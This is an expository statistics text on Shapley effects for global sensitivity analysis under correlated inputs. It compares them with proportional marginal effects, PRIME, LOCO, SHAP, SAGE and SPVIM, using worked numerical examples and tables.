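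Iooss and Prieur studied how correlation moves the effects. With two inputs, write a for β1 times the standard deviation of X1, and b for the same product for X2. Their result rearranges to

Var f × Sh_1 = a² + rab + (r²/2)(b² − a²)

The first term is the input's own variance, and the second is half of the covariance term 2rab in Var f. The third moves variance from the input with the larger own variance to the one with the smaller. The amounts of variance attributed to the two inputs differ by (a² − b²)(1 − r²), which shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. If b = 0, X2 gets a share of r²/2 even though f does not use it. The next section discusses this result.

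The inputs' percentage shares can behave differently from the amounts, because the output variance also changes with the correlation. With a = 2 and b = 1, X1's share is 0.80 without correlation, 0.66 at r = 0.5 and 0.53 at r = 0.9. At r = −0.5 it rises to 0.875, because the output variance has shrunk faster than the gap between the two inputs' amounts, and it falls back to 0.5 only as r nears −1. Owen and Prieur describe the approach to 1/2 as steady for Gaussian inputs and a linear f, but this is true only when the correlation makes the two terms reinforce each other.

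Their exponential example doesn't follow the pattern even then. For f = exp(2X1 + X2), with inputs of variance 1, their formula gives X1 a share of 0.68 at r = 0, 0.73 at r = 0.8 and 0.5 at r = 1. In the linear model, a correlation of 0.8 instead reduces X1's share from 0.80 to 0.57.

### Inputs that determine each other

The limit of 1/2 follows from a more general result. Owen and Prieur prove that, for any f, two inputs have equal Shapley effects if there is a bijection between them, meaning that each exactly determines the other. Adding either input to a set A gives the same information and hence the same gain, so the symmetry axiom makes their effects equal. In their extreme example, f = 10⁶X1 + X2 and X1 = 10⁶X2. X1 has a far larger coefficient and a far larger variance, yet each input has a Shapley effect of 1/2. This is reasonable because f can be written as a function of either input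 alone.

Owen and Prieur also show that any one-to-one transformation of a single input, such as a logarithm, leaves the effects unchanged, just as a change of units does. But recoding two inputs jointly can change the shares drastically, so an input's Shapley effect depends on which other inputs are in the list. In f = X1 + X2 with r = 0.9, suppose the dataset contains the difference D = X2 − X1 instead of X2. For example, X1 might be last year's price and D the change since then. The information and the output are the same, but D alone explains nothing about f, and the Shapley effect of X1 rises from 0.5 to 0.975.

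### Impossible combinations

Holes in the input distribution are no obstacle either. Owen and Prieur consider the weight of a sea turtle. X1 is 1 if the turtle is bearing eggs, X2 is 1 if it is male, and the two are never both 1. The usual way of estimating Sobol indices, which keeps some inputs and redraws the others independently, would create egg-bearing males. Shapley effects need only best guesses from X1, from X2 and from both, which all exist. (Estimating them requires draws from the conditional distributions, which can be hard to obtain.)

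Suppose that half the turtles are male, 20% are bearing eggs and 30% are females without eggs. Suppose also that eggs add 10 kg to a female's weight and that males weigh 20 kg less than females without eggs. The variance of weight is then 156 kg². Knowing whether a turtle is bearing eggs explains 81 of this, and knowing its sex explains 144. By Owen and Prieur's formula, the Shapley effects are 0.30 for eggs and 0.70 for sex. If every female were bearing eggs, each input would determine the other, and each would have a Shapley effect of 0.5.

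### Bounds on the effects under dependence

With two inputs, the Shapley effect is always exactly midway between the first-order and total indices, whichever is larger. Iooss and Prieur call this position between the two a "sandwich effect", and they found it in several models with three inputs. These include the Ishigami function with correlated X1 and X3. But they also found a counterexample:

f = X1 + X2X3

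The model is Y = X1 + X2X3, where the inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and only X1 and X3 are correlated, with correlation r. If r² = 0.5, the first-order and total Sobol indices of X3 are both 0.25, but its Shapley effect is 0.29. The output variance is 2. Adding X3 to the known inputs raises the explained variance by 0.5 if X3 is added first and by 0.5 if it is added last, and the Sobol indices reflect only these two cases. The Shapley effect averages over all orders, including those where X3 is added after X2 alone. In that case the explained variance rises by 1.5, because knowing X3 then determines the product X2X3 and also gives information about X1. The Shapley effect exceeds both indices whenever r² is strictly between 3/7 and 3/5.

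Lamboni (2026), in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, proves bounds on the Shapley effect that hold when inputs are dependent. Lamboni writes each input as a function of the inputs that come before it and a new variable independent of them. For example, if X1 and X2 are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, then X2 = rX1 + √(1 − r²) Z, where Z is independent of X1. The model is then a function of independent variables, so its variance can be decomposed in the usual way. Lamboni computes the first-order and total components of the new variable for every set of inputs that might come first, and averages them with Shapley's weights. These averages are the main and total dependent sensitivity indices, and the Shapley effect lies between them.

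The proof considers how much explained variance each input adds when it joins the known inputs. This gain is the component of the input's new variable alone plus that variable's interactions with the variables already known, but not with those added later. Each gain is therefore at least the first-order component and at most the total one, and averaging preserves both inequalities. For the product X1X2 at r = 0.9, the ordinary first-order and total indices are 0.90 and 0.10. Lamboni's are 0.45 and 0.55, on either side of the Shapley effect of 0.5.

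For linear functions of Gaussian inputs, the main and total dependent indices both equal the Shapley effect. Lamboni also gives upper bounds based on the model's gradients, which take less computation and can help screen out unimportant inputs. The only test of these bounds uses a sum of three Gaussian inputs under ten sets of correlations, and they came close to the exact values for only some sets. Because the dependent indices equal the Shapley effects in that model, the test can't show how tightly the indices enclose the effects when a model has interactions.

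## Credit for inputs the model does not use

Let the model be f = X1, and let X2 be a second input that the model does not use. Both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. X1 explains all of the output variance, and X2 alone explains r² of it because it carries information about X1. Adding X2 before X1 increases the explained share by r², while adding it after X1 increases it by nothing. The Shapley effect of X2 is the average of the two, r²/2, and that of X1 is the remaining 1 − r²/2. At r = 0.9, the effects are 0.405 for X2 and 0.595 for X1. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this credit to an unused input "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*.

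Adding more unused inputs makes the problem worse. Suppose the list contains ten stand-ins for X1, each equal to 0.9·X1 plus its own independent noise and scaled to variance 1. The Shapley effect of X1 falls to 0.15, and the ten stand-ins share the other 0.85. Cho and Joseph describe the extreme case, f = X1 + X2 with d perfectly correlated inputs, where every input gets 1/d whether the formula uses it or not. With 100 inputs, X1 and X2 get 1% each and look negligible. An analyst who knows which inputs are copies can avoid this by treating them as one input, which then gets the sum of their gains.

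### Should an unused input get zero?

The objection to Shapley effects is that they give positive shares to inputs absent from the formula, which should get zero importance. On this view, they mislead anyone who reads them as a guide to what matters in the model.

The disagreement is over whether the zero rule is right, not over the arithmetic. Herin and colleagues take the rule from the exclusion property in linear regression, which says that an input with a coefficient of zero should have zero importance. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose a version for any model, in which an input should have zero importance exactly when it carries no further information about the output once all the other inputs are known. They are concerned with scientific discovery, where a positive importance for an irrelevant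 gene or chemical counts as a false finding. Shapley's dummy axiom is much weaker, because it guarantees zero only to an input that adds nothing to any set of inputs, including the empty set.

Owen and Prieur argue that when two inputs determine each other, the function can be written in terms of either, so an input's absence from the formula reflects only how someone happened to write it. The critics accept this much. Herin and colleagues define an unused input only for distributions in which no input is an exact function of the others, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues make the same assumption.

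Owen and Prieur note that an input with a zero coefficient can have a positive Shapley effect. Their argument about interchangeable formulas doesn't justify this when X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9. The two inputs then differ often enough to show which one produces the output, and no formula without X1 gives the right values.

An advantage of r²/2 is that it rises smoothly to 1/2 as r approaches 1. A measure that sums to 1 and obeys the zero rule must give X2 a value of 0 even at r = 0.999. If it also treats identical inputs equally, it must give X2 a value of 1/2 at r = 1, so it cannot vary smoothly with the correlation. This jump is a practical problem because, in real data, a correlation of 0.9999 is rarely distinguishable from a perfect one.

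Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions: which inputs the code reads, and which inputs help predict the output. For f = X1 at r = 0.9, the total index of X2 is 0, so the output can be computed without X2. The first-order index of X2 is 0.81, so someone who can't observe X1 can still explain most of the output's variance using X2. The Shapley effect of X2 is 0.405, the average of the two indices, and answers neither question.

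The objection therefore holds when an analyst uses Shapley effects to find out which inputs a model uses. It is weaker when the analyst cares about shared information. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where floor area and number of rooms carry overlapping information. Discounting both inputs makes sense for someone who wants each one's unique contribution, but not for someone who only wants useful predictors.

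### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues designed proportional marginal effects (PME) to give unused inputs a share of zero, while keeping every share nonnegative and the total equal to 1. PME differ from Shapley effects in two ways.

The first change is to define the worth of a set A as its total index, the share of variance left unexplained when every input outside A is known. The total index is zero exactly when the output can be computed without the inputs in A. Explained variance lacks this property, since c({2}) = r² in the example even though the model does not use input 2. Switching to the total index would leave Shapley effects unchanged, but it can change the shares that other allocation rules assign.

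The second change is to share in proportion and not equally. With two inputs whose total indices are T_1 and T_2,

PME_1 = T_1 / (T_1 + T_2) and PME_2 = T_2 / (T_1 + T_2)

For f = X1, T_2 is zero and T_1 is 1 − r², so X1 gets everything at any correlation short of perfect.

With more inputs, PME averages each input's gains over all orders of joining, as the Shapley effect does, but the orders have unequal weights. The weight of an order is proportional to

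1 / (the product of the worths of the successive sets that the order builds up)

An order gets a very large weight if its first sets have values close to zero. When an input has a tiny total index, the orders in which it joins first therefore get almost all the weight, and its gain in those orders equals its total index.

Shapley's rule also follows from a different fairness principle, balanced contributions, under which removing either of two players changes the other's share by the same amount. The proportional rule follows from a version that requires the same ratio instead. Herin and colleagues prove that, if no input is a function of the others, PME is zero for every input in the largest set the model can do without and positive for all other inputs.

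Take f = X1 + X2 + bX3, where X1 and X3 have correlation r and X2 is independent of both. X2's share is 1/Var f under both PME and the Shapley effects. The remaining variance, 1 + b² + 2rb, comes from X1 + bX3. PME splits it between X1 and X3 in the ratio 1 to b², whatever the correlation. The Shapley effects split it by the two-input formula from the previous section. At r = 0.9 the shares are as follows.

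| b | Shapley effect of X1 | Shapley effect of X3 | PME of X1 | PME of X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2975 | 0.2025 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.2977 | 0.2028 | 0.5004 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.5 | 0.364 | 0.319 | 0.546 | 0.137 |
| 1 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.396 |

Cho and Joseph single out the case b = 0.001, where the formula uses X3 but removing its term would hardly change the output. The Shapley effect of X3 is 0.2028 and its PME is 0.0000005. Deleting unused inputs beforehand might not fix the Shapley effects, because X3 isn't strictly unused. A careful deletion rule could keep it, and it would then be credited with a fifth of the variance.

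Herin and colleagues also tried both measures on a model of a robot arm with four segments, whose output is the distance from the shoulder to the tip. They made the four angles strongly correlated and required each segment to be no longer than the one before. From 2,000 simulated points, the Shapley effects of the angles ranged only from 6% to 10%. PME gave the second angle 15% and the others 5% to 8%, and it raised the share for the first segment's length from 35% to 48%. Herin and colleagues consider this ranking clearer. The PME shares are more spread out, but the model uses all eight inputs, so the test can't show how either measure treats an unused one, and there is no agreed right answer to compare the shares with.

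### Objections to PME

PME's most obvious drawback is that its values can jump. For f = 2X1 + X2, PME gives the inputs 0.8 and 0.2 at every correlation below 1. At a correlation of 1, both total indices are zero, and the definition that Herin and colleagues extended to cover this case gives 0.5 to each input. Cho and Joseph show that the extended rule is discontinuous at such points because, when two worths shrink to zero together, the limit depends on how fast each one shrinks.

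PME also changes the shares when inputs are independent, even though unused inputs already get no credit in that case. For the Ishigami function, applying the PME formula to the total indices given earlier lowers the share of X1 from 0.436 to 0.388 and raises that of X3 from 0.122 to 0.170. Herin and colleagues saw the same shift in a version with Gaussian inputs.

Another objection to PME is that it violates strong monotonicity, which follows from Young's theorem because PME is efficient and symmetric. For example, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, PME credits X2 with a variance of 0.91 in f = 3X1 + X1X2. Reducing the coefficient 3 to 1 leaves every gain of X2 unchanged, but its credit drops to 0.67. Shapley's rule gives X2 a credit of 0.5 in both cases.

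PME can also be hard to estimate. It requires the worth of all 2^d − 1 non-empty sets of inputs. Shapley effects require the same quantities, so an analyst can compute both from one set of model runs. But PME divides by them, so when a true worth is close to zero, a small estimation error can produce a large change in the result. Cho and Joseph ran an existing nearest-neighbour estimator of PME, with a correction for noisy outputs, on 100 samples of data about concrete strength. All 100 results contained a negative share, and in the worst result the shares ran from −3.58 to 2.55.

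Herin and colleagues describe their testing as limited. They recommend proportional marginal effects (PME) for deciding which inputs to fix or prioritize, and Shapley effects for exploring a model, because Shapley effects also detect inputs that matter only through correlation with other inputs.

### Screening first: PRIME

Cho and Joseph introduced proportional inclusive marginal effects (PRIME) in October 2026 for noisy data where the formula is unknown. PRIME computes PME on a shortlist of inputs. The shortlist starts with the inputs that a linear regression ranks highest. The procedure then adds whichever input most improves prediction, as long as the improvement exceeds a margin for chance, and afterwards drops any input whose removal worsens prediction by no more than that margin. PME divides the variance among the inputs left on the shortlist, and all others get zero. If the shortlist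 contains every input needed to compute the noise-free output, PRIME gives the same shares as PME on the full list, even if the shortlist also contains a few surplus inputs.

To estimate explained variance, PRIME fits a small linear regression around each data point instead of averaging the point's nearest neighbours. Averaging treats the function's slope within a neighbourhood as noise, which is a serious error when data are sparse.

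The main test used the Friedman function, a standard benchmark:

Y = 10 sin(πX1X2) + 20(X3 − 1/2)² + 10X4 + 5X5 + noise

Cho and Joseph added five unused inputs, each paired with an active one, and varied the correlation within the pairs. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true shares. With a correlation of 0.9 and 100 observations, the average error was 0.103 for PRIME and 0.748 for the nearest-neighbour version of PME. With 500 observations, the errors were 0.045 and 0.843. PRIME was more accurate in all nine combinations of sample size and correlation. Most of this advantage comes from the local regressions rather than the screening, since PRIME without screening had errors of 0.134 with 100 observations and 0.058 with 500 at the same correlation of 0.9.

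A second comparison tells us more about the sharing rules because Cho and Joseph applied both to the same estimates of explained variance. At a correlation of 0.9, the true Shapley effects of the five unused inputs add up to 0.372. The estimates were 0.393 with 100 observations and 0.377 with 500. Since more data brings the estimate closer to 0.372, the credit for unused inputs comes from the Shapley effects themselves, not from sampling error. The corresponding PME estimates were 0.023 and 0.012, and the true value is zero.

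On the concrete data, PRIME ranked the water-to-binder ratio and the concrete's age highest, which agrees with engineering knowledge. The nearest-neighbour version of PME usually gave the ratio little weight. PRIME's figures were not entirely stable, though. Over repeated samples of 824 of the 1,030 mixtures, the ratio's median share was 0.455, and half of the shares fell between 0.438 and 0.478. On the full data, its share was 0.385.

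PRIME can also give a zero to an input that the model uses. Cho and Joseph tested three engineering formulas with six, seven and eight active inputs, and with 500 observations PRIME never kept all the active inputs. The shares were still accurate, with median errors of about 0.01 to 0.02 when the list had 500 inputs, because the missing inputs had little influence. If two inputs are exact copies, PRIME gives all the credit to the one it keeps, while PME on the full list would split it between them. The guarantee about shortlists doesn't cover this case, because it assumes only one smallest set of sufficient inputs.

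### Decorrelated leave-one-out importance

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance is a simpler measure that does not assign shares. It is the increase in prediction error when the analyst refits the model without an input. Under squared error, this is the total index before division by Var f. An unused input gets zero, but so do two active inputs that are copies of each other, because each can replace the other.

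*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) explains that every gain in a Shapley effect is also a leave-one-out loss in a smaller model. When f = X1, all of X2's credit comes from the model that lacks X1. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman argue that Shapley values are much more complicated than LOCO, take much more computation, and offer little beyond it.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, correct for the way correlation shrinks LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) importance. They keep the function unchanged but compute the loss as if the input were independent of all the others. For a linear function of inputs with variance 1, this gives the input's squared coefficient. At any correlation below 1, X1 and X2 therefore get values of 1 and 0 when f = X1, and 1 and 1 when f = X1 + X2.

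These values are not shares of the output variance. In f = X1 + X2 they add up to 2, while the variance is 3.8 at r = 0.9 and 0.2 at r = −0.9. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept wider confidence intervals in exchange for removing the correlation. Wider intervals are to be expected, because the measure depends on the function's values at combinations of inputs that the data rarely contain. When two inputs are perfectly correlated, the data contain no such combinations and the measure can't be determined.

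### Marginal instead of conditional expectations

Another option is to keep Shapley's rule but use a marginal expectation as the best guess instead of a conditional one. A conditional expectation uses what the known inputs X_A reveal about the unknown ones. A marginal expectation fixes X_A at its known values and averages over the unknown inputs as though they were independent of X_A. For f = X1, the average over X1 is then zero whatever the value of X2, so knowing X2 changes nothing. X2 therefore adds nothing to any set, and its share is zero by the dummy axiom.

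A related family of measures also shows which inputs the model's code uses. An analyst shuffles the values of one input among the data points and records how much a fitted model's error rises, without refitting the model. For f = X1 + X2, shuffling X1 raises the mean squared error by 2 whatever the correlation r between the inputs, while dropping X1 and refitting raises it by 1 − r². *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives this contrast for linear regression in general. The increase from shuffling reflects the input's coefficient even when the input is redundant, while the increase from refitting reflects only what the other inputs can't replace. The paper does not argue that either notion of importance is better.

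The drawback is that marginal expectations evaluate the model at combinations of inputs that may never occur. In the sea turtle example from the previous section, drawing sex and eggs separately makes 10% of the imaginary turtles egg-bearing males. A fitted model will return a weight for them, but that weight can't be checked against data. Two formulas that agree on every real turtle can differ by any amount on egg-bearing males, which makes their marginal importances differ even though their conditional Shapley effects are identical.

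Negative shares can also return, because the variance of the marginal best guess, unlike explained variance, can fall when another input becomes known. For a linear function, this variance is the variance of the sum of the known terms. Owen and Prieur point out that if it is used as the worth, an input's Shapley value is the covariance of its term with the output, which can be negative. In f = X1 + 0.5X2 at r = −0.9, the output variance is 0.35, and the shares are 1.57 for X1 and −0.57 for X2.

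### Causal and asymmetric variants

Neither the code nor the correlations show where the variation in an output begins. Suppose again that f = X1 and r = 0.9. It seems right to credit X2 with the variation it passes on if X2 is a cause of X1, such as a gene that affects a protein level, but wrong to credit it with anything if it is only an effect of X1.

Asymmetric Shapley values average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. If X2 causes X1, X2 must come first, and the Shapley effects are 0.81 for X2 and 0.19 for X1. If X1 causes X2, they are 0 for X2 and 1 for X1. The ordinary Shapley effect of X2 is 0.405, the average of 0.81 and 0.

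van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply the idea to predicting relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Genes influence the stage of the disease, which in turn predicts survival, so a model that already contains the stage improves little when it gets the genetic data as well. Leave-one-out importance then suggests that genes hardly matter. With genes, disease stage and a confounder such as age, van de Wiel and colleagues permit only the three orders in which genes come before stage, out of six. In their simulations this clearly raised the importance of the genes. They treat all of the gene measurements as a single input, which also avoids dilution. They use conditional expectations, on the grounds that an analysis that accounts for the direction of a dependence should also account for the dependence.

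Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, go further and replace observed values of the other inputs with interventions, which set an input to a value and cut its link to its causes. In their example, a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose. Ordinary Shapley values for the predicted risk of diabetes give carbohydrates a negative influence, because a large breakfast explains a high reading that would otherwise point to diabetes. Someone could misread this as a health benefit of breakfast. A glucose level set by intervention gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so the influence of carbohydrates disappears.

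Their method explains individual predictions rather than dividing output variance, but it shows how much the zero rule depends on the question. The best predictor of diabetes uses carbohydrates to correct the glucose reading. Carbohydrates must therefore have positive importance under Reyero Lobo and colleagues' rule, but they should have none under Martin and Haufe's causal standard.

Both causal variants require knowing which inputs cause which, and observational data generally can't determine this. With two inputs, reversing the assumed causal arrow changes X2's credit from 0.81 to 0.

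## What Shapley effects measure compared with SHAP and SAGE

Shapley's rule can divide any quantity that has a value for every set of inputs. In the previous sections that quantity was mostly explained variance, but machine-learning software often divides something else. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish between dividing a single prediction, the variance of the model's output, and the model's accuracy in predicting a real outcome. The resulting Shapley values can be completely different for the same model.

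The function g_A = E[f(X) | X_A] is the best guess at the output given the inputs in A. Its variance is the explained variance c(A).

### Dividing one prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which explains a single prediction by dividing it among the inputs. At a point x, the worth of A is the value of g_A when the inputs in A have the values they take at x. This is the average output when no inputs are known and f(x) when all are known, so the SHAP values sum to f(x) − E[f(X)].

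At X1 = X2 = 1 and X3 = −1, the example function f = 2X1 + X2 + X2X3 + X1X2X3 has an output of 1, and its average output is 0. The SHAP values are 5/3 for X1, 1/6 for X2 and −5/6 for X3, so X3 lowers this prediction. If X3 is 1 instead, the output is 5 and the SHAP values are 7/3, 11/6 and 5/6. SHAP values can be negative and change from point to point, while each input has a single Shapley effect, which is never negative.

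Recent releases of a popular SHAP tool for tree models use marginal expectations by default instead of conditional ones (Gnasso, 2026, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*). The two versions of SHAP agree when inputs are independent, but the relations below hold in general only for the conditional version.

### Averaging SHAP values over the data

Many analysts rank inputs globally by averaging their absolute SHAP values over a dataset. *φ-Table* (2025) describes this as common practice, and *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes that scientists tend to do it even though purpose-built global measures exist. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) regard it as a heuristic.

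Suppose each input of the example function is −1 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is still 0 and its variance still 1. The mean absolute SHAP values are then 2, 1 and 0.5. They rank the inputs in the same order as the Shapley effects, but they sum to 3.5, while the output variance is 7. As percentages of their sum, they are 57%, 29% and 14%, compared with Shapley effects of 62%, 26% and 12%. If the inputs were Gaussian with the same means and variances, the mean absolute SHAP values would change but the Shapley effects would not.

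Shapley effects and mean absolute SHAP values can rank inputs differently. Let f = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are independent. X1 is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X2 is zero 96% of the time and otherwise −10 or 10 with equal probability. The SHAP values equal the values of the inputs, so their mean absolute values are 1 for X1 and 0.4 for X2. But the variances are 1 and 4, so the Shapley effects are 0.2 and 0.8. The rankings differ because variance gives rare, large deviations more weight than absolute values do.

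There is a way to recover the division of variance from SHAP values. Write φ_j for the SHAP value of input j, which varies from point to point. Then

Var f × Sh_j = Cov(φ_j, f(X))

This holds because the covariance of g_A with the output is c(A), so each gain in the best guess becomes a gain in explained variance. An input therefore gets credit for variance to the extent that its SHAP values covary with the output. Taking the absolute values of the SHAP values discards this information, and squaring them instead doesn't solve the problem. For √2 · X1X2, with independent inputs of variance 1, the mean squares are 1/2 each and sum to half of the output variance, because they omit the covariance between the two inputs' SHAP values.

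### Output variance and predictive accuracy

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert and colleagues proposed, involves an outcome Y that the model is meant to predict. The worth of A is the reduction in expected loss when the model predicts from the inputs in A instead of always predicting its average output. With squared error, this is

v(A) = E[(Y − E f(X))²] − E[(Y − g_A)²]

Expanding the squares gives

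v(A) = c(A) + 2 Cov(Y − f(X), g_A)

The first term is the worth used to compute Shapley effects. The second depends on the model's errors, Y − f(X). If f(x) is the true mean of Y given X = x, for every x, the errors are uncorrelated with every function of the inputs, so the second term is zero. SAGE values then equal Shapley effects before division by Var f.

The formula shows that the two measures agree whenever the model's errors are uncorrelated with each g_A. This is weaker than the condition above, which Covert and colleagues call the only case in which they agree. Suppose Y = X1 + X2, with independent inputs of variance 1, and the model is f = X1. The error is X2, which is uncorrelated with X1, so both measures give X1 a value of 1 and X2 a value of 0, even though the model misses half of the outcome's variance.

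If the errors are correlated with the predictions, SAGE values and Shapley effects can have opposite signs. Let Y = X1 and let the model be f = X2, again with independent inputs of variance 1. X2 accounts for all of the output variance, so its Shapley effect is 1. But predicting 0 every time gives a mean squared error of 1, while predicting X2 gives E[(X1 − X2)²] = 2. Using X2 raises the error by 1, so its SAGE value is −1. Both measures give X1 a value of 0 because the model ignores it.

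A less extreme model is f = 2X1, again with Y = X1, which uses the right input but doubles its effect. X1 accounts for all of the output variance of 4, but the model predicts no better than a constant, so the SAGE value of X1 is 0.

Shapley effects don't involve Y, so they can't show whether a model's reliance on an input is helpful. Covert and colleagues used SAGE to check this for a model trained on a bank's marketing data. When they shifted the month by one in the test data, the SAGE value for month fell well below its value on the unaltered data.

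SAGE also works for classification, where variance is less natural. With cross-entropy loss and a model that gives the true class probabilities, the worth of A is the mutual information between Y and X_A, which is how much the inputs in A reduce uncertainty about the class.

### Importance in the population

SAGE measures what a particular model gains from its inputs. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, instead ask what any model could gain. In their Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM), the worth of A is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses only the inputs in A. If accuracy means R², the fraction of the outcome's variance that a predictor explains, this worth is

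Var(E[Y | X_A]) / Var Y

SPVIM is thus a property of the population and doesn't depend on a fitted model. Williamson and Feng estimated it for predicting deaths in intensive care and got similar results with different learning algorithms. For the wrong model f = X2 above, the three measures all differ.

| Measure | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley effect of f | 0 | 1 |
| SAGE value of f | 0 | −1 |
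| SPVIM, using R² | 1 | 0 |

X2 drives the output, the model would be more accurate without it, and a better model would use X1.

Shapley effects and SPVIM values are on different scales when the outcome is noisy, even if the model is the true conditional mean. Suppose Y is the example function plus independent noise with variance 1.75. The best possible R² is then 7/8.75 = 0.8. The function's Shapley effects sum to 1, but the SPVIM values sum to 0.8. X1 has a Shapley effect of 0.619 and an SPVIM value of 0.495.

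Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, refit a regression for each set of inputs and apply Shapley's weights to the reductions in training loss. Adding an input never raises the training loss in their setup, so even an irrelevant input can get a positive score by fitting noise in a finite sample. They therefore provide a significance test that corrects for using the same data to select and test the inputs. Its exact guarantee requires Gaussian noise of known variance.

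In this literature, a measure's name does not reliably indicate what it divides among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts SAGE under the heading "Global Shapley Effects", although SAGE's formula includes the outcome Y. Conversely, Gnasso defines a "conditional SAGE" that replaces Y with the model's output f(X). The worth of A is then c(A) − Var f. Subtracting a constant from every worth changes no gains, so this measure is the Shapley effect before normalisation. For a linear function with coefficients 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 and independent inputs of variance 1, Gnasso's values are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which are the variance components.

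SAGE also gives credit to unused inputs, because its worths match those of Shapley effects when the model is accurate. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on only one of two Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.6. They estimated SAGE with gradient boosting on 10,000 samples, and the irrelevant input received positive importance on average over 100 repetitions. For an accurate model, the r²/2 formula predicts that this input's share is 18%.

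### Leave-one-covariate-out as a total index

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance, the rise in error after refitting without an input, has the same connection to Sobol indices that SPVIM has to Shapley effects. To see why, let m(X) be the true conditional mean of Y, and m_−j the best prediction from every input except j. The errors Y − m(X) are uncorrelated with any function of the inputs, so under squared error

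E[(Y − m_−j)²] − E[(Y − m)²] = E[(m − m_−j)²] = E[Var(m(X) | X_−j)]

Dividing the last expression by Var m gives the total Sobol index. In the noisy version of the example function, dropping X3 raises the mean squared error by 2, so the best achievable R² falls from 0.8 to 0.57. Using X_j alone instead of a constant lowers the mean squared error by c({j}), and dividing c({j}) by Var m gives the first-order index.

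These identities describe the function m, which a fitted model only approximates. If Y = X1 and the fitted model is f = X2, the total index of X2 in f is 1, but its LOCO importance is 0 because the best predictor of Y doesn't depend on X2.

Shapley's rule averages an input's performance over smaller models, most of which predict poorly. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why anyone should care how the input performs in those models.

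*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is Y = ZW plus noise, where Z and W are independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. A third input, Q, has a correlation of ρ with Z but does not appear in the formula. Q predicts nothing alone and adds nothing once Z and W are known, so its first-order and total indices are both zero. But Q helps a model that has W and lacks Z, so its Shapley effect is positive. At ρ = 0.9, the Shapley effects are 0.135 for Q, 0.23 for Z and 0.635 for W. W has a larger effect than Z, despite their equal roles in the formula, because Q can partly replace Z but not W.

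### Recovering importance with tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that take a table of labelled examples as context and predict new rows without further training. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested whether such models, which often predict as well as boosted trees, can also recover how important each input is. They compared two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three boosted-tree methods and the elastic net, a penalised linear regression.

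They generated data from known functions of Gaussian inputs, so they could calculate the true importances exactly. The 48 scenarios combined 200 or 1,000 observations, 10 or 50 inputs, four types of function, and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within certain pairs of inputs. For some pairs, the function used the average of the two inputs. For others, it used only one input, and the other was a proxy for it. They ran each scenario 50 times.

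Their three numerical targets are closely related to the indices in this reference. Each is based on the worth Var(E[Y | X_A]), which independent noise does not affect. "Marginal" importance is the first-order index before division by the function's variance, "conditional" importance is the total index, and "Shapley" importance is the Shapley effect. The estimators were single-input refits, LOCO and SAGE, respectively.

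The table below gives the average rank correlation between estimated and true importance for the nonlinear functions, leaving out inputs that were pure noise. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Target | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81–0.87 | −0.03 |
| Conditional | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.21 |
| Shapley (10 inputs only) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.82 | −0.04 |

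The foundation models had a clear advantage on marginal importance, a smaller one on conditional importance and almost none on Shapley importance. Part of the marginal advantage may come from refitting the boosted trees on a single input with settings tuned on all inputs, which can cause overfitting.

For functions made up only of interactions, the foundation models had F1 scores of about 0.95 for identifying the inputs with positive Shapley importance, where 1 is a perfect selection. CatBoost matched them, XGBoost scored 0.89, and the elastic net, which can't represent interactions, scored 0.36.

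These figures average over the three correlation levels, so they don't show how recovery changes as correlation rises. One result for conditional importance is reported separately, at a correlation of 0.9 with 1,000 observations, 50 inputs and only interactions. In that setting, TabPFN-3 scored about 0.67 and TabICLv2 about 0.57 on identifying the important inputs, while boosted trees averaged 0.75.

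Ranking inputs by conditional importance is difficult at that correlation because the conditional importance of inputs that matter can be tiny, as with the sum X1 + X2 earlier. Such an input can then rank lower than an irrelevant one because of a small estimation error.

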